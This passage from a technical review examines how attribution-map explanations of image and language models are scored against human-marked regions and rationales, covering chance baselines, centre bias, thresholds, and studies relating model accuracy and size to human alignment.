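Region size can also affect comparisons between attribution methods. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used questions about artificial scenes in which the relevant objects are known. In one test, layer-wise relevance propagation had a mean rank accuracy of 0.72 and integrated gradients 0.53. When the test included only regions larger than 1,000 pixels, the scores were 0.73 and 0.65, so the gap shrank by more than half.

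Evaluators sometimes enlarge the region. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that a coarse map could miss the object slightly and still score a hit. This also raises the chance level. If the 20 marked pixels form a 4 by 5 block in the middle of the image, a one-pixel margin enlarges it to 6 by 7, and a random guess hits 42% of the time instead of 20%. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of attribution maps for mammograms, accepts a peak within 5 mm of the lesion and calculates the chance level from this larger zone.

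The same audit rescales mass so that a uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the region. It compares the importance per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{M/\pi}{(1-M)/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the region's share of the total area. Each unit stands for a factor of two. In the 100-pixel image, the marked pixels have 61/20 units of importance each and the others 39/80, a ratio of about 6.3, so $\lambda$ is about 2.6. Since the logarithm is undefined when the lesion gets no importance at all, the audit first mixes 1% of a uniform map into every attribution map.

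For ranked words, the chance level depends on the length of the text and the share of marked words. A random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.45 when three of ten words are marked, but 0.23 when twenty of a hundred are marked. Evaluators can also estimate the chance level by drawing random explanations, as Prasad and colleagues did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches the number of random words to the average number that one of its explanation methods extracts, because a longer selection would include more marked words by chance.

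### Objects in the middle of the picture

A random guess can be too weak a baseline, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a baseline that always points to the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection that contained the horse tag. Input gradients scored 76% to 79%, depending on the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation on a small network scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre baseline.

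The baseline fell to 42.6% on pictures where the object covered less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class also appeared. It scored 27.7% on COCO, where objects are often smaller and scenes more crowded. A pointing-game score of 70% would therefore be impressive on COCO, though unremarkable on the first dataset.

Research on gaze has the same problem, since people look near the middle of almost any picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) uses AUC, here the share of pairs in which a map ranks a place that someone looked at above a comparison place. It corrects for the centre in two ways:

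- It subtracts the score of a map that is simply brightest in the middle.
- It takes the comparison places from where people looked in other pictures instead of from anywhere in the image. These places are also mostly central, so a preference for the centre no longer helps.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) notes that a pure centre map scores at chance level when the comparison places come from other pictures. But *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that this correction may favour maps biased towards the edges. The correction may also be too harsh for alignment scores, because a classifier that relies on the engine should get credit even if the engine is in the middle of the photograph. Reporting the centre map's score beside the alignment score avoids having to decide how much credit to remove.

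### Where to draw the line

Measures that compare sets need a threshold to decide which pixels of a graded map count as important. In the 100-pixel image, the method picked out the top 25. Suppose 9 of the top 10 pixels lie in the human region, and 18 of the top 50:

| Pixels kept | Shared | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

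The model and the map are the same in every row, but the first row alone suggests that the model relies on a small part of the object, while the last suggests that it relies on the object and much of the background.

Boggust and colleagues use different thresholds for different attribution methods. For input gradients, they keep pixels whose score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the number of pixels can vary by image. For LIME, they keep the five regions that most increase the score. For integrated gradients on text, they add words in order of importance until the model reaches 85% confidence with those words alone. They advise against comparing scores obtained with different thresholds or attribution methods. They also advise against keeping a fixed number of parts when the human regions vary greatly in size, because large regions would then get low IoU and GTC scores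 however well the model behaved.

A generous threshold can limit the IoU. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities* keeps every word whose score is at or above the median for its text, which is at least half the words. If people marked 20 words out of 100, the best possible IoU under this rule is 20/50, or 0.40, so a low IoU may reflect how few words people marked.

One remedy is to report results at several thresholds. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some attention layers removed, calculates precision, recall and F1 for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the input. It also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not require choosing a single threshold.

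Changing the method and threshold together can alter a score more than changing the model. Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. With input gradients, cut off at one standard deviation above the mean, average IoU lay between 0 and 0.2. With Grad-CAM, cut off at half the maximum scale value, it lay between 0.1 and 0.6. A model with an IoU of 0.2 would therefore be among the best with input gradients and near the bottom with Grad-CAM. Even when the method is the same, Bang and colleagues don't consider scores for transformers and convolutional networks directly comparable, because input gradients on image transformers often highlight the rectangular patches that these models divide a picture into.

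### Rescaling between chance and the human ceiling

Simply dividing a score by the human ceiling is misleading for measures whose chance level is above 0. Suppose two people's maps of the 100-pixel image have an average IoU of 0.65. The model's 0.50 is then 77% of the human level, but a random map would reach 19%. Subtracting the chance level from both numbers gives a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for human agreement:

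$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.13}{0.65 - 0.13} \approx 0.71$$

The difference is greater for AUC, which has a chance level of 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0.60 reaches 75% of a human ceiling of 0.80 by plain division, but only 33% when 0.5 is first subtracted from both. Christian and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for this reason when they put several measures of attention on a common scale. The four models they tested ranked in largely the same order across the measures, with an average rank agreement of 0.87 out of 1.

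### Averaging over a dataset

To describe a model instead of a single decision, Bang and colleagues average the score $A_i$ of each input over a dataset of $N$ inputs:

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

In the pointing game, the score is the share of hits. Zhang and colleagues calculate this share separately for each class and then average the classes, so a class with thousands of pictures counts the same as one with fifty. Averaging by class can rank models differently from pooling all the pictures if one model does badly on rare classes.

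Across the 195 classifiers, average IoU and the average pointing-game score produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Bang and colleagues conclude that the measures are interchangeable for comparing models, but not for judging how well a single model is aligned. The size of a difference between models still depends on the measure. In Baniecki and colleagues' X-ray networks, training that pushed the maps out of the radiologists' outlines lowered the hit rate for atelectasis from 0.11 to 0.03, but the average IoU only from about 0.08 to 0.07.

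An average hides reliance on a cue that appears in only some pictures. It also doesn't show whether the model was right when it relied on the expected parts.

### Eight patterns of model behaviour

Shared Interest, Boggust and colleagues' method, addresses this by sorting inputs into eight patterns based on the three overlap measures and whether the prediction was correct. The examples in the table come from a ResNet50 classifier, with LIME maps and boxes drawn around the labelled objects.

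| Pattern | Prediction | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Uses almost the whole trailer truck |
| Sufficient subset | Correct | High SC, low GTC | Recognises a tractor mainly by its tyre |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | Recognises a snowmobile by the rider's helmet |
| Context dependent | Correct | High GTC, low SC | Uses a streetcar and its tracks |
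| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | Uses the moped but answers "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Uses the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart and answers "whippet" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | Uses a building behind a moped and answers "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | Uses a trailer truck and the field beside it and answers "harvester" |

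Some of these examples reveal more about the data than about the model. "Motor scooter" is hardly a mistake for a moped, and the picture labelled "moped" does contain a church. The shopping-cart picture shows a weakness of using boxes to mark the expected parts. The dogs sit inside the box around the cart, so their faces count as expected parts even though they don't belong to the cart.

The patterns also apply to text. Boggust and colleagues used them on a network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. For one review, the network gave the right rating but relied on the word "zilch", which referred to the taste. This is a case of sufficient context, and it suggests that the network had learned that a beer's taste and aroma tend to get similar ratings.

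Analysts have to choose what counts as high and low, and Boggust and colleagues recommend basing the choice on the distribution of scores. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, treat coverage of 0.25 or less as low and 0.75 or more as high. By these limits, the 100-pixel image has a high GTC but an SC that is neither high nor low, so it fits none of the patterns based on coverage. The patterns can also overlap. A locomotive classifier that relies only on the 6 squares around the cab, out of 30 that people marked, has an SC of 1, a GTC of 0.2 and an IoU of 0.2. If its answer is correct, it fits both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context", although it uses no context. Analysts can avoid labelling it "sufficient context" by checking SC and GTC before IoU.

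### What a dermatologist and a researcher learned

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist who wanted to judge whether to trust a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. They had trained a ResNet50 to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.822. The human maps were outlines of the lesions. During a 30-minute session, the dermatologist looked at examples of each pattern and chose which to explore further.

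The malignant lesions in the human-aligned group gave the dermatologist some confidence in the model. The dermatologist found the context-dependent group, where the model used both the lesion and the skin around it, more interesting than alarming. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the pigmented area, so the model might have been detecting changes that doctors miss. When the model used only part of a lesion, the dermatologist agreed with its answers but worried that it was not using other signs of cancer.

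The sufficient-context and distractor groups changed the dermatologist's verdict on the model. In many of these images, the model relied on skin far from the lesion or on artefacts in the photograph. Some artefacts appeared only in benign images in this dataset, so they predicted the label there but would not in a clinic. The dermatologist would have accepted a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were, said, "I would discard the model." Looking at random images might not have revealed how often this happened.

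The session involved only one doctor and a model trained for four passes through the data, so it is better evidence that the groups are useful than that the decision was right. Testing the model on malignant lesions with the same artefacts would have shown how much harm the artefacts did. The case also shows why an expert needs to interpret low coverage. The dermatologist saw reliance on skin outside the outline as a possible strength if the model also used the lesion, but as a fault otherwise.

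A machine-learning researcher who used the method on beer reviews looked at those where the words the model relied on lay entirely outside the human-marked passage. Some had incomplete or incorrect annotations, which the researcher had never noticed when skimming an unsorted file. The researcher also noticed that the model could rate a beer's appearance correctly from the word "beautiful" alone. SC was high because the word lay inside the marked passage, but "beautiful" is general praise that could also describe the taste.

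Boggust and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse. A user paints any region of a picture, and the program returns the labels whose attribution maps best match it. In a photograph labelled "otterhound", painting just the dog's snout returned dog breeds, and painting a person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Because the user supplies the region, the method needs no annotated dataset.

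### Do people judge a match the same way?

People's judgements of a map depend on how it is displayed, unlike a score calculated with a formula. Zhao and colleagues showed 90 participants Grad-CAM maps and asked whether the maps captured the object in the picture. One group of 30 saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines, and the third saw binary masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. For each of 60 pictures, participants saw nine versions of the same map, drawn with different settings, and selected all the ones they thought matched the object.

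When the IoU between the map and the object was low, the type of display made little difference to how many versions participants accepted. For every 0.1 increase in IoU, they accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour versions and 0.80 more of the heatmaps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people used the graded colours to disregard weakly highlighted areas, which they could not do with a mask.

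Participants were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted 3.59 of the nine versions on average when the map covered the object and extended past its edges, but 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. IoU does not make this distinction. In the 100-pixel image, a 40-pixel map that includes all 20 marked pixels has an IoU of 20/40, and a 10-pixel map entirely inside the marked region has an IoU of 10/20, so both score 0.50.

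Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous maps, and their participants, mostly laypeople, judged whether a map fitted an object, not whether a model was sound. The preference still matters for anyone who checks maps by eye for spurious cues, because the 40-pixel map, which people are more likely to accept, includes 20 pixels of background where such a cue could lie. The 10-pixel map includes no background.

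## Do more accurate language models rely on the words people expect?

More accurate language models do not consistently rely more on the words people expect. In 2020, Prasad and colleagues found that the larger, more accurate version of a model matched people's explanations less well than the smaller one. Later studies found that the match can improve as a model learns a task, and that larger models predict readers' eye movements better. Those studies measured different things, so they qualify the earlier result but do not overturn it.

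### Three ways to turn an explanation into word scores

Prasad and colleagues used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an inference dataset that people built by trying to fool a language model. Each annotator received a passage and a label, then wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model was likely to misclassify. If the model did misclassify it, the annotator explained in free text why the label was right and what had probably misled the model.

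Suppose the passage is "The locomotive entered service in 1932" and the hypothesis is "The locomotive is less than 50 years old", which contradicts it. The annotator explains, "It dates from 1932, but the model probably can't subtract years." Prasad and colleagues used three methods to turn such an explanation into a score for each input word.

The hard score is 1 for every input word that also occurs in the explanation, except common words such as "the", and 0 for every other word. Here "1932" and "years" get 1. The number 50 gets 0 although it is necessary for the subtraction, and "locomotive" gets 0 because the annotator wrote "it" instead.

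Soft scores come from a second network with the same design as the model being tested. This network receives the passage, the hypothesis and an explanation, and must predict both the label and whether the explanation belongs to this example or another. Integrated gradients then estimates how much each input word influenced the network's output, and these estimates serve as the human scores. The method can pick up pronouns and paraphrases, but only if the second network has learned its task. For the two simplest models that Prasad and colleagues tested, the second network was right only 19% and 21% of the time. Guessing among six equally common answers would be right about 17% of the time.

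For expert scores, three of the paper's authors read each explanation and marked the input words they thought the annotator considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it. This took so long that they did it for only 60 examples.

On the model's side, Prasad and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the correct label and kept only the size of each word's score, not its sign. For each example, they then calculated the correlation $r$ between the human scores and the model's. Some correlation can arise for trivial reasons, for instance if a model gives high importance to a frequent word in every text. They therefore calculated a second correlation, $r_R$, with human scores from the explanation of a randomly chosen other example, and subtracted it:

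$$\Delta\mathcal{A} = \tanh\Bigl(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\bigl[\operatorname{arctanh}(r) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_R)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $D$ is the set of examples. The function arctanh, known here as the Fisher transformation, stretches correlations near −1 and 1 so that their distribution suits standard significance tests, and tanh converts the average back. If $r$ is 0.40 and $r_R$ is 0.15 for a single example, the result is about 0.27, close to the plain difference of 0.25. A score of 0 means that the real explanation matched the model no better than a random one did.

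### Results for eight models

Six of the eight models were the "base" and "large" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are pretrained transformers. The others were BInferSent, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Annotators had written explanations only for examples that a model had misclassified, so Prasad and colleagues scored each of the eight models only on examples that it also misclassified. All eight models misclassified the 60 examples that had expert scores.

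| Model | Accuracy on ANLI | Hard, all errors | Soft, all errors | Expert, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| BInferSent | 40.0% | 0.12 | below 0.01 | 0.29 |
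| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The base version scored higher than the large version in every pair and on every measure. ELECTRA-large was the most accurate model, yet its expert score was about half that of BERT-base. The bag-of-words model scored close to 0, so being small was not enough for a good match. But BInferSent, which was only 40% accurate, had a higher expert score than any large transformer.

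Prasad and colleagues tested whether alignment correlated with accuracy. On the 60 examples, the expert score correlated with accuracy at 0.42, but only because the bag-of-words model did poorly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04 for expert scores, −0.09 for hard scores and 0.04 for soft scores, and none of these was significant.

Prasad and colleagues also expected well-aligned models to do better on HANS, a test that models fail if they use shallow rules, such as assuming that a passage entails a hypothesis if it contains all the hypothesis's words. The correlations with accuracy on HANS were 0.04, −0.21 and 0.23 for hard, soft and expert scores, and again none was significant. They suggest this may be because HANS concerns general rules, while their explanations concern single examples. Word scores may also be poorly suited to finding such rules. Given "The engineer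 beside the locomotive slept", a model may wrongly accept "The locomotive slept" because the passage contains all its words. The model then relies on "locomotive" and "slept", which a person would probably mark too, but combines them incorrectly.

They concluded that accuracy and importance alignment are complementary and that developers should evaluate models on both.

### How far the result holds

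The evidence that accuracy and alignment are uncorrelated is weaker than the evidence that base and large versions differ. On the full set of errors, hard scores correlated with accuracy at 0.39 (p = 0.01), though the bag-of-words model may have caused this too. Across the averages in the table, the correlation between accuracy and the hard score is about 0.15 with that model and −0.46 without it. Among the six transformers, it is about −0.84. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and the large version was also the more accurate one in each pair, so the data cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. These figures give developers no reason to use accuracy as a substitute for measuring alignment.

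The scores cover only errors, so they show whether models fail in the way people expect, but not whether they rely on the expected words when they are right. A more accurate model also makes its errors on a different and perhaps harder set of examples. This difference can't explain the gap between base and large versions on the 60 shared examples, because every model got all of them wrong.

Dropping the sign also loses information. If "1932" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but the annotator had named it as the reason for the right one, the model and the annotator would still count as matching. Prasad and colleagues dropped the sign because the explanations mixed reasons for the label with guesses about the model's mistake, and the researchers had no way to separate them. The annotators were also guessing about the model they had just fooled, not the eight models in the table.

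The three kinds of human score hardly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.24 between hard and expert scores, 0.14 between soft and expert, and 0.11 between hard and soft. This makes any single value in the table uncertain, but it makes the difference between base and large versions more convincing, because that difference appears in all three kinds of score.

The remaining doubt is about the attribution method. Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its theoretical properties. If its maps are less faithful for larger models, the scores would fall with size even if large and small models relied on the same words.

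### Fine-tuning and the match with rationales

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to large language models and tracked the models during fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The tasks were natural language inference (e-SNLI), checking claims against evidence (FEVER), and identifying a person's medical occupation from a short biography (MedicalBios).

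For each text, they took the highest-scored words, as many as people had marked, and computed the F1 score between the two sets. The table gives F1 in percent for gradient × input, before and after ten passes through the training data.

| Task | Random words | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 26.5 | 40.5 → 42.7 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 44.6 → 49.2 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 36.4 → 39.2 | 31.0 → 38.1 | 35.3 → 36.3 |
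| MedicalBios | 22.0 | 40.1 → 45.4 | 37.8 → 35.4 | 45.6 → 46.7 |

The match improved in eight of the nine cases. On FEVER, it also correlated with accuracy from one pass to the next (0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama 2 and 0.70 for Llama 3). On MedicalBios, where the models were already at least 83% accurate, the correlation was weaker, and there was none for Llama 2.

This doesn't contradict Prasad and colleagues, who compared different finished models. Fayyaz and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. A correlation can also be strong when the effect is small. On FEVER, for example, Llama 3 gained only one point and finished 2.4 points above random words. Comparing the three models shows no clear pattern. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 was more accurate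 on FEVER than Mistral (70% against 62%) but had a slightly lower F1.

The results for e-SNLI before fine-tuning show that an above-chance score can be misleading. Mistral answered 31% of these examples correctly, and its answer never changed, even when Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input. Yet its F1 was 14 points above that of random words. The words may have slightly shifted the probability of the correct label without changing the answer.

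Masking became informative after fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, masking the words that gradient × input ranked highest changed 41% to 46% of answers, compared with 27% to 28% for random words. Masking the words people had marked changed 50% to 51%. The order was the same on FEVER. The models therefore depended on the human-marked words more than their attribution maps indicated, so an F1 below 50% probably understates how closely the words the models relied on match the words people marked.

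The results also depend on the attribution method. Attention weights had the lowest F1 of three attribution methods in all nine combinations of fine-tuned model and task. But in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), attention matched the human rationales best, with an F1 of 0.60, ahead of integrated gradients.

### Words that models name themselves

Researchers can also ask a language model which words support its answer. This produces a self-explanation rather than an attribution map. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the features driving an answer often differ from those emphasized in the model's explanation. Studies of self-explanations are still relevant because they cover newer and larger models.

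*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models first answered a question about a text and, if they were right, picked out the words that supported the answer. Agreement with the words people picked, measured as Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short English film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles that might describe forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about climate change.

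Accuracy also fell from the reviews to the other two tasks, so it roughly tracked agreement with people's word choices across tasks, but it did not across models. On the forced-labour articles, Gemma 3 had the lowest average classification score of the four models (0.52, against 0.64 for Llama 3.1), but its chosen words were among the closest to people's. The low values for climate claims partly reflect disagreement between people, whose average kappa was only 0.36.

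Brandl and Eberle also computed attribution maps, using gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. The highest attribution scores often fell on the marker that opens every text and, in news articles, also on publishers' names and dates. A model may need the opening marker for its internal processing, but no person would mark it as evidence. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to leave out such markers before scoring, because keeping them can give a model a low score for reasons unrelated to the evidence it used.

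The widest range of sizes appears in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, then rewrote it with as few changes as possible so that its own answer would change, and finally classified the new version. The score for alignment is the share of edits that fall inside the human rationale:

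$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{\text{edits inside the rationale}}{\text{all edits}}$$

If people marked only "superb" in "a truly superb film from 1932", and a model changes the phrase to "a truly dreadful film from 1933", one of the model's two edits changes a marked word, so the score is 0.5.

This score rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78), and so did the share of rewritten texts that changed the model's answer (0.87). The trend is the opposite of what Prasad and colleagues found, but rewriting a text takes a different skill from classifying it. A small model may rely on "superb" to classify the review and still edit the wrong word because it follows the instruction poorly.

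When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to name the key words before editing the text, the edits matched human rationales better but changed the models' answers less often. The prompt produced the better match, which did not reflect what drove the answers.

### Readers' backward glances

Researchers can use readers' eye movements to compare language models of different sizes without asking the models any questions. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 51 people reading five science articles, one sentence at a time. They counted regressive saccades, in which the eyes jump back from one word to an earlier one. If a reader reaches "it" and looks back at "locomotive", the count for that pair of words goes up by one. Every attention head in a language model has an attention weight for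 the same pair, so Gao and colleagues used the weights from all the heads in a layer to predict each reader's counts. They fitted the predictions on some sentences and tested them on others.

The predictions improved steadily from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to the 65-billion-parameter version. The four sizes of GPT-2, all below 2 billion parameters, had the lowest scores and did not differ significantly from one another. Larger models were also better at predicting the next word of the articles, so a kind of accuracy and a kind of human likeness increased together here.

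Some of the increase may come from the method. A layer of the smallest LLaMA has 32 attention heads and a layer of the largest has 64, so the prediction can use twice as many inputs. Gao and colleagues also reported each model's best layer, and the largest model has 80 layers, compared with 32 in the smallest. Testing on new sentences limits this advantage but may not remove it. However, the number of heads per layer also roughly doubles from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, from 12 to 25, without any clear improvement.

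Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made no difference. Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned versions of LLaMA, predicted eye movements no better than the original models of the same size. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) had compared 25 models with and without tuning and also found no clear gain in how well they matched reading behaviour. Gao and colleagues mention, however, that earlier work found a moderate improvement for tuned Falcon models.

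Training on images may have more effect. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings to compare three language models of about 7 billion parameters with versions trained further on images and text. All the models received only text in the test. The image-trained versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted backward eye movements modestly but significantly better than the original models, but the image-trained version of Mistral did not. The extra training had also changed Mistral's internal representations the least. Wu and colleagues chose the layer using only the training sentences, which partly avoids the problem of picking the best layer afterwards.

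Results from other comparisons of gaze with attention or gradients vary with the model, the layer and the reading task, according to two 2025 publications that survey them, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* and *OASST-ETC Dataset*.

This evidence doesn't show that larger models rely on the words people consider reasons. Readers look back for many purposes, such as recovering from a misreading, and these readers weren't choosing a label. Attention weights are also weak evidence of reliance, as Pinier and colleagues' experiments on gaze-like heads showed.

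### Which models remain untested

None of these studies computed attribution maps for a leading model of 2026. The largest model whose maps they compared with human rationales had 12 billion parameters, and the largest whose attention they compared with human gaze was a LLaMA model from 2023. Fayyaz and colleagues tested the only commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They could only ask these models to name important words, because the developer does not publish the weights that outsiders would need to compute gradients or read attention. Among the models asked this way, GPT-4 Turbo chose words that best matched people's choices on all three tasks.

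Evidence is also missing for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Brandl and Eberle tested Qwen3, which can do this, but with the feature switched off.

The 2020 comparison by Prasad and colleagues also still needs repeating with modern models. A new study would need one family of open models in several sizes, human rationales for correct and incorrect answers, and accuracy measured on the same texts. It would also need a deletion test at each size, because otherwise a change in how faithful the attribution maps are could look like a change in what the models rely on.

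## Do more accurate image models rely on the regions people expect?

In the largest comparisons so far, more accurate image classifiers matched people's importance maps better, but only up to a certain accuracy. Above that, the match got worse, and in one study the most accurate classifier matched people's maps no better than a far weaker one. Most of the evidence for this decline comes from one research group, which used gradient-based attribution maps throughout, so some of the decline may come from the attribution maps rather than the classifiers.

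### 84 networks and the ClickMe maps

Fel and colleagues compared 84 image networks available by 2022 with the maps from ClickMe, the game in which people paint the parts of a picture that identify the object. Most were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture. Ten were vision transformers, which split the picture into square patches and use attention to combine them.

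They used input gradients because they needed an attribution method that would work on every network without special settings. For each picture, they calculated the rank correlation between the network's gradient map and the average of the players' maps. They then divided the result by the human ceiling of 0.66.

DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38% of the ceiling. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network (85.8% on ImageNet) but reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The raw correlations were therefore about 0.25 for DenseNet121 and 0.15 for the other two.

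Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the middle. This average map is the same for every picture, but only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher.

The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Among the best networks available, none combined top accuracy with a match as good as DenseNet121's. But DenseNet121 beat BagNet33 on both, so not every gain in accuracy made the match worse. The trade-off also appeared with the maps from Clicktionary, the two-player game, and when the researchers shrank the ClickMe comparison maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients is unlikely to be the cause.

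### A test that needs no attribution maps

Two observers can rely on the same region and still use it differently. To test for this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs in which 1% to 100% of the important pixels were visible against scrambled noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if its top label was any kind of animal. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the object became visible.

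More accurate networks again tended to be less like people on this test. This is the best evidence that the decline is real, because the test doesn't depend on the networks' attribution maps. However, it measures something different from the ClickMe comparison. BagNet33 was the most human-like network on this test, although it had only 22% alignment with the ClickMe maps. The two measures had a correlation of 0.51 across the standard networks. The correlation between this test and alignment with the Clicktionary maps was only 0.21, which was not significant.

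### Training a network on people's maps

Fel and colleagues also developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, to find out whether a network could be both accurate and well aligned. It adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Compute the network's gradient map for a training picture that has a ClickMe map.
2. Make a series of coarser and coarser copies of both maps, because players' brushstrokes are not precise to the pixel.
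3. Rescale each copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set negative values to 0 so that only the most important areas count.
4. Measure the distance between the two maps at every level of coarseness and add it to the usual penalty for wrong labels.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \bigl\lVert z(P_i(E))^+ - z(P_i(H))^+ \bigr\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

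where $E$ is the gradient map, $H$ the human map, $P_i$ the $i$-th level of coarseness, $z$ the rescaling, and $^+$ the removal of negative values. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the penalty for wrong labels, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small. For pictures without a ClickMe map, the first term drops out.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way and compared them with standard versions on pictures not used in training. Alignment rose in all four. For ViT, a vision transformer, it rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also became more accurate, while EfficientNetB0 barely changed. High accuracy therefore does not require a poor match with people. But some of ViT's gain in accuracy may come from other changes to its training. Fel and colleagues checked that the same training without human maps reproduced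 the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50, but they report no such check for ViT.

The higher alignment scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the harmonizer trains the same gradient maps that the score measures. Baniecki and colleagues' X-ray networks raised the same problem. The test with partly visible pictures is more convincing, because ViT's decisions on them became much more like people's even though the harmonizer did not train it to do this.

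Harmonizing ViT did not, however, bring its attention-rollout maps closer to the ClickMe maps. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.393 for the standard version and 0.38 for the harmonized one. They infer that the harmonizer changes how ViT uses visual information but not where it attends.

### Alignment rises, then falls

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the ClickMe comparison to networks from TIMM, a public library covering about a decade of image models. They used smoothed gradients for the attribution maps. Alignment rose with accuracy until it peaked at an adversarially trained ResNet50, then fell steeply among more accurate networks. The 2022 figures also fit this pattern, with higher alignment for DenseNet121 than for the less accurate BagNet33 or the more accurate ConvNeXt.

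Differences in training data and methods helped to explain alignment among networks below the turning point, but not among those above it. Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have learned to use features that people don't, such as background textures. Fel and colleagues had also considered that networks might simply have become better than people at the task. But ImageNet's labels contain errors, and they thought it equally likely that networks were gaining accuracy from shortcuts in the dataset.

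The network at the peak was adversarially trained, which is some reason for caution. Adversarial training trains a network on pictures with small changes designed to fool it, until such changes have little effect on its answers. Since a gradient measures the response to small changes, this training could make gradient maps cleaner without an equal change in the regions the network relies on. *Sparks of Explainability* also reports a link between a network's robustness and how well its explanations match human reasoning.

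Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys' brains. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons in an area involved in object recognition. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse. This result doesn't depend on gradient maps, but it concerns the networks' internal activity, so it can't show which parts of a picture the networks rely on.

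### 195 networks and object boxes

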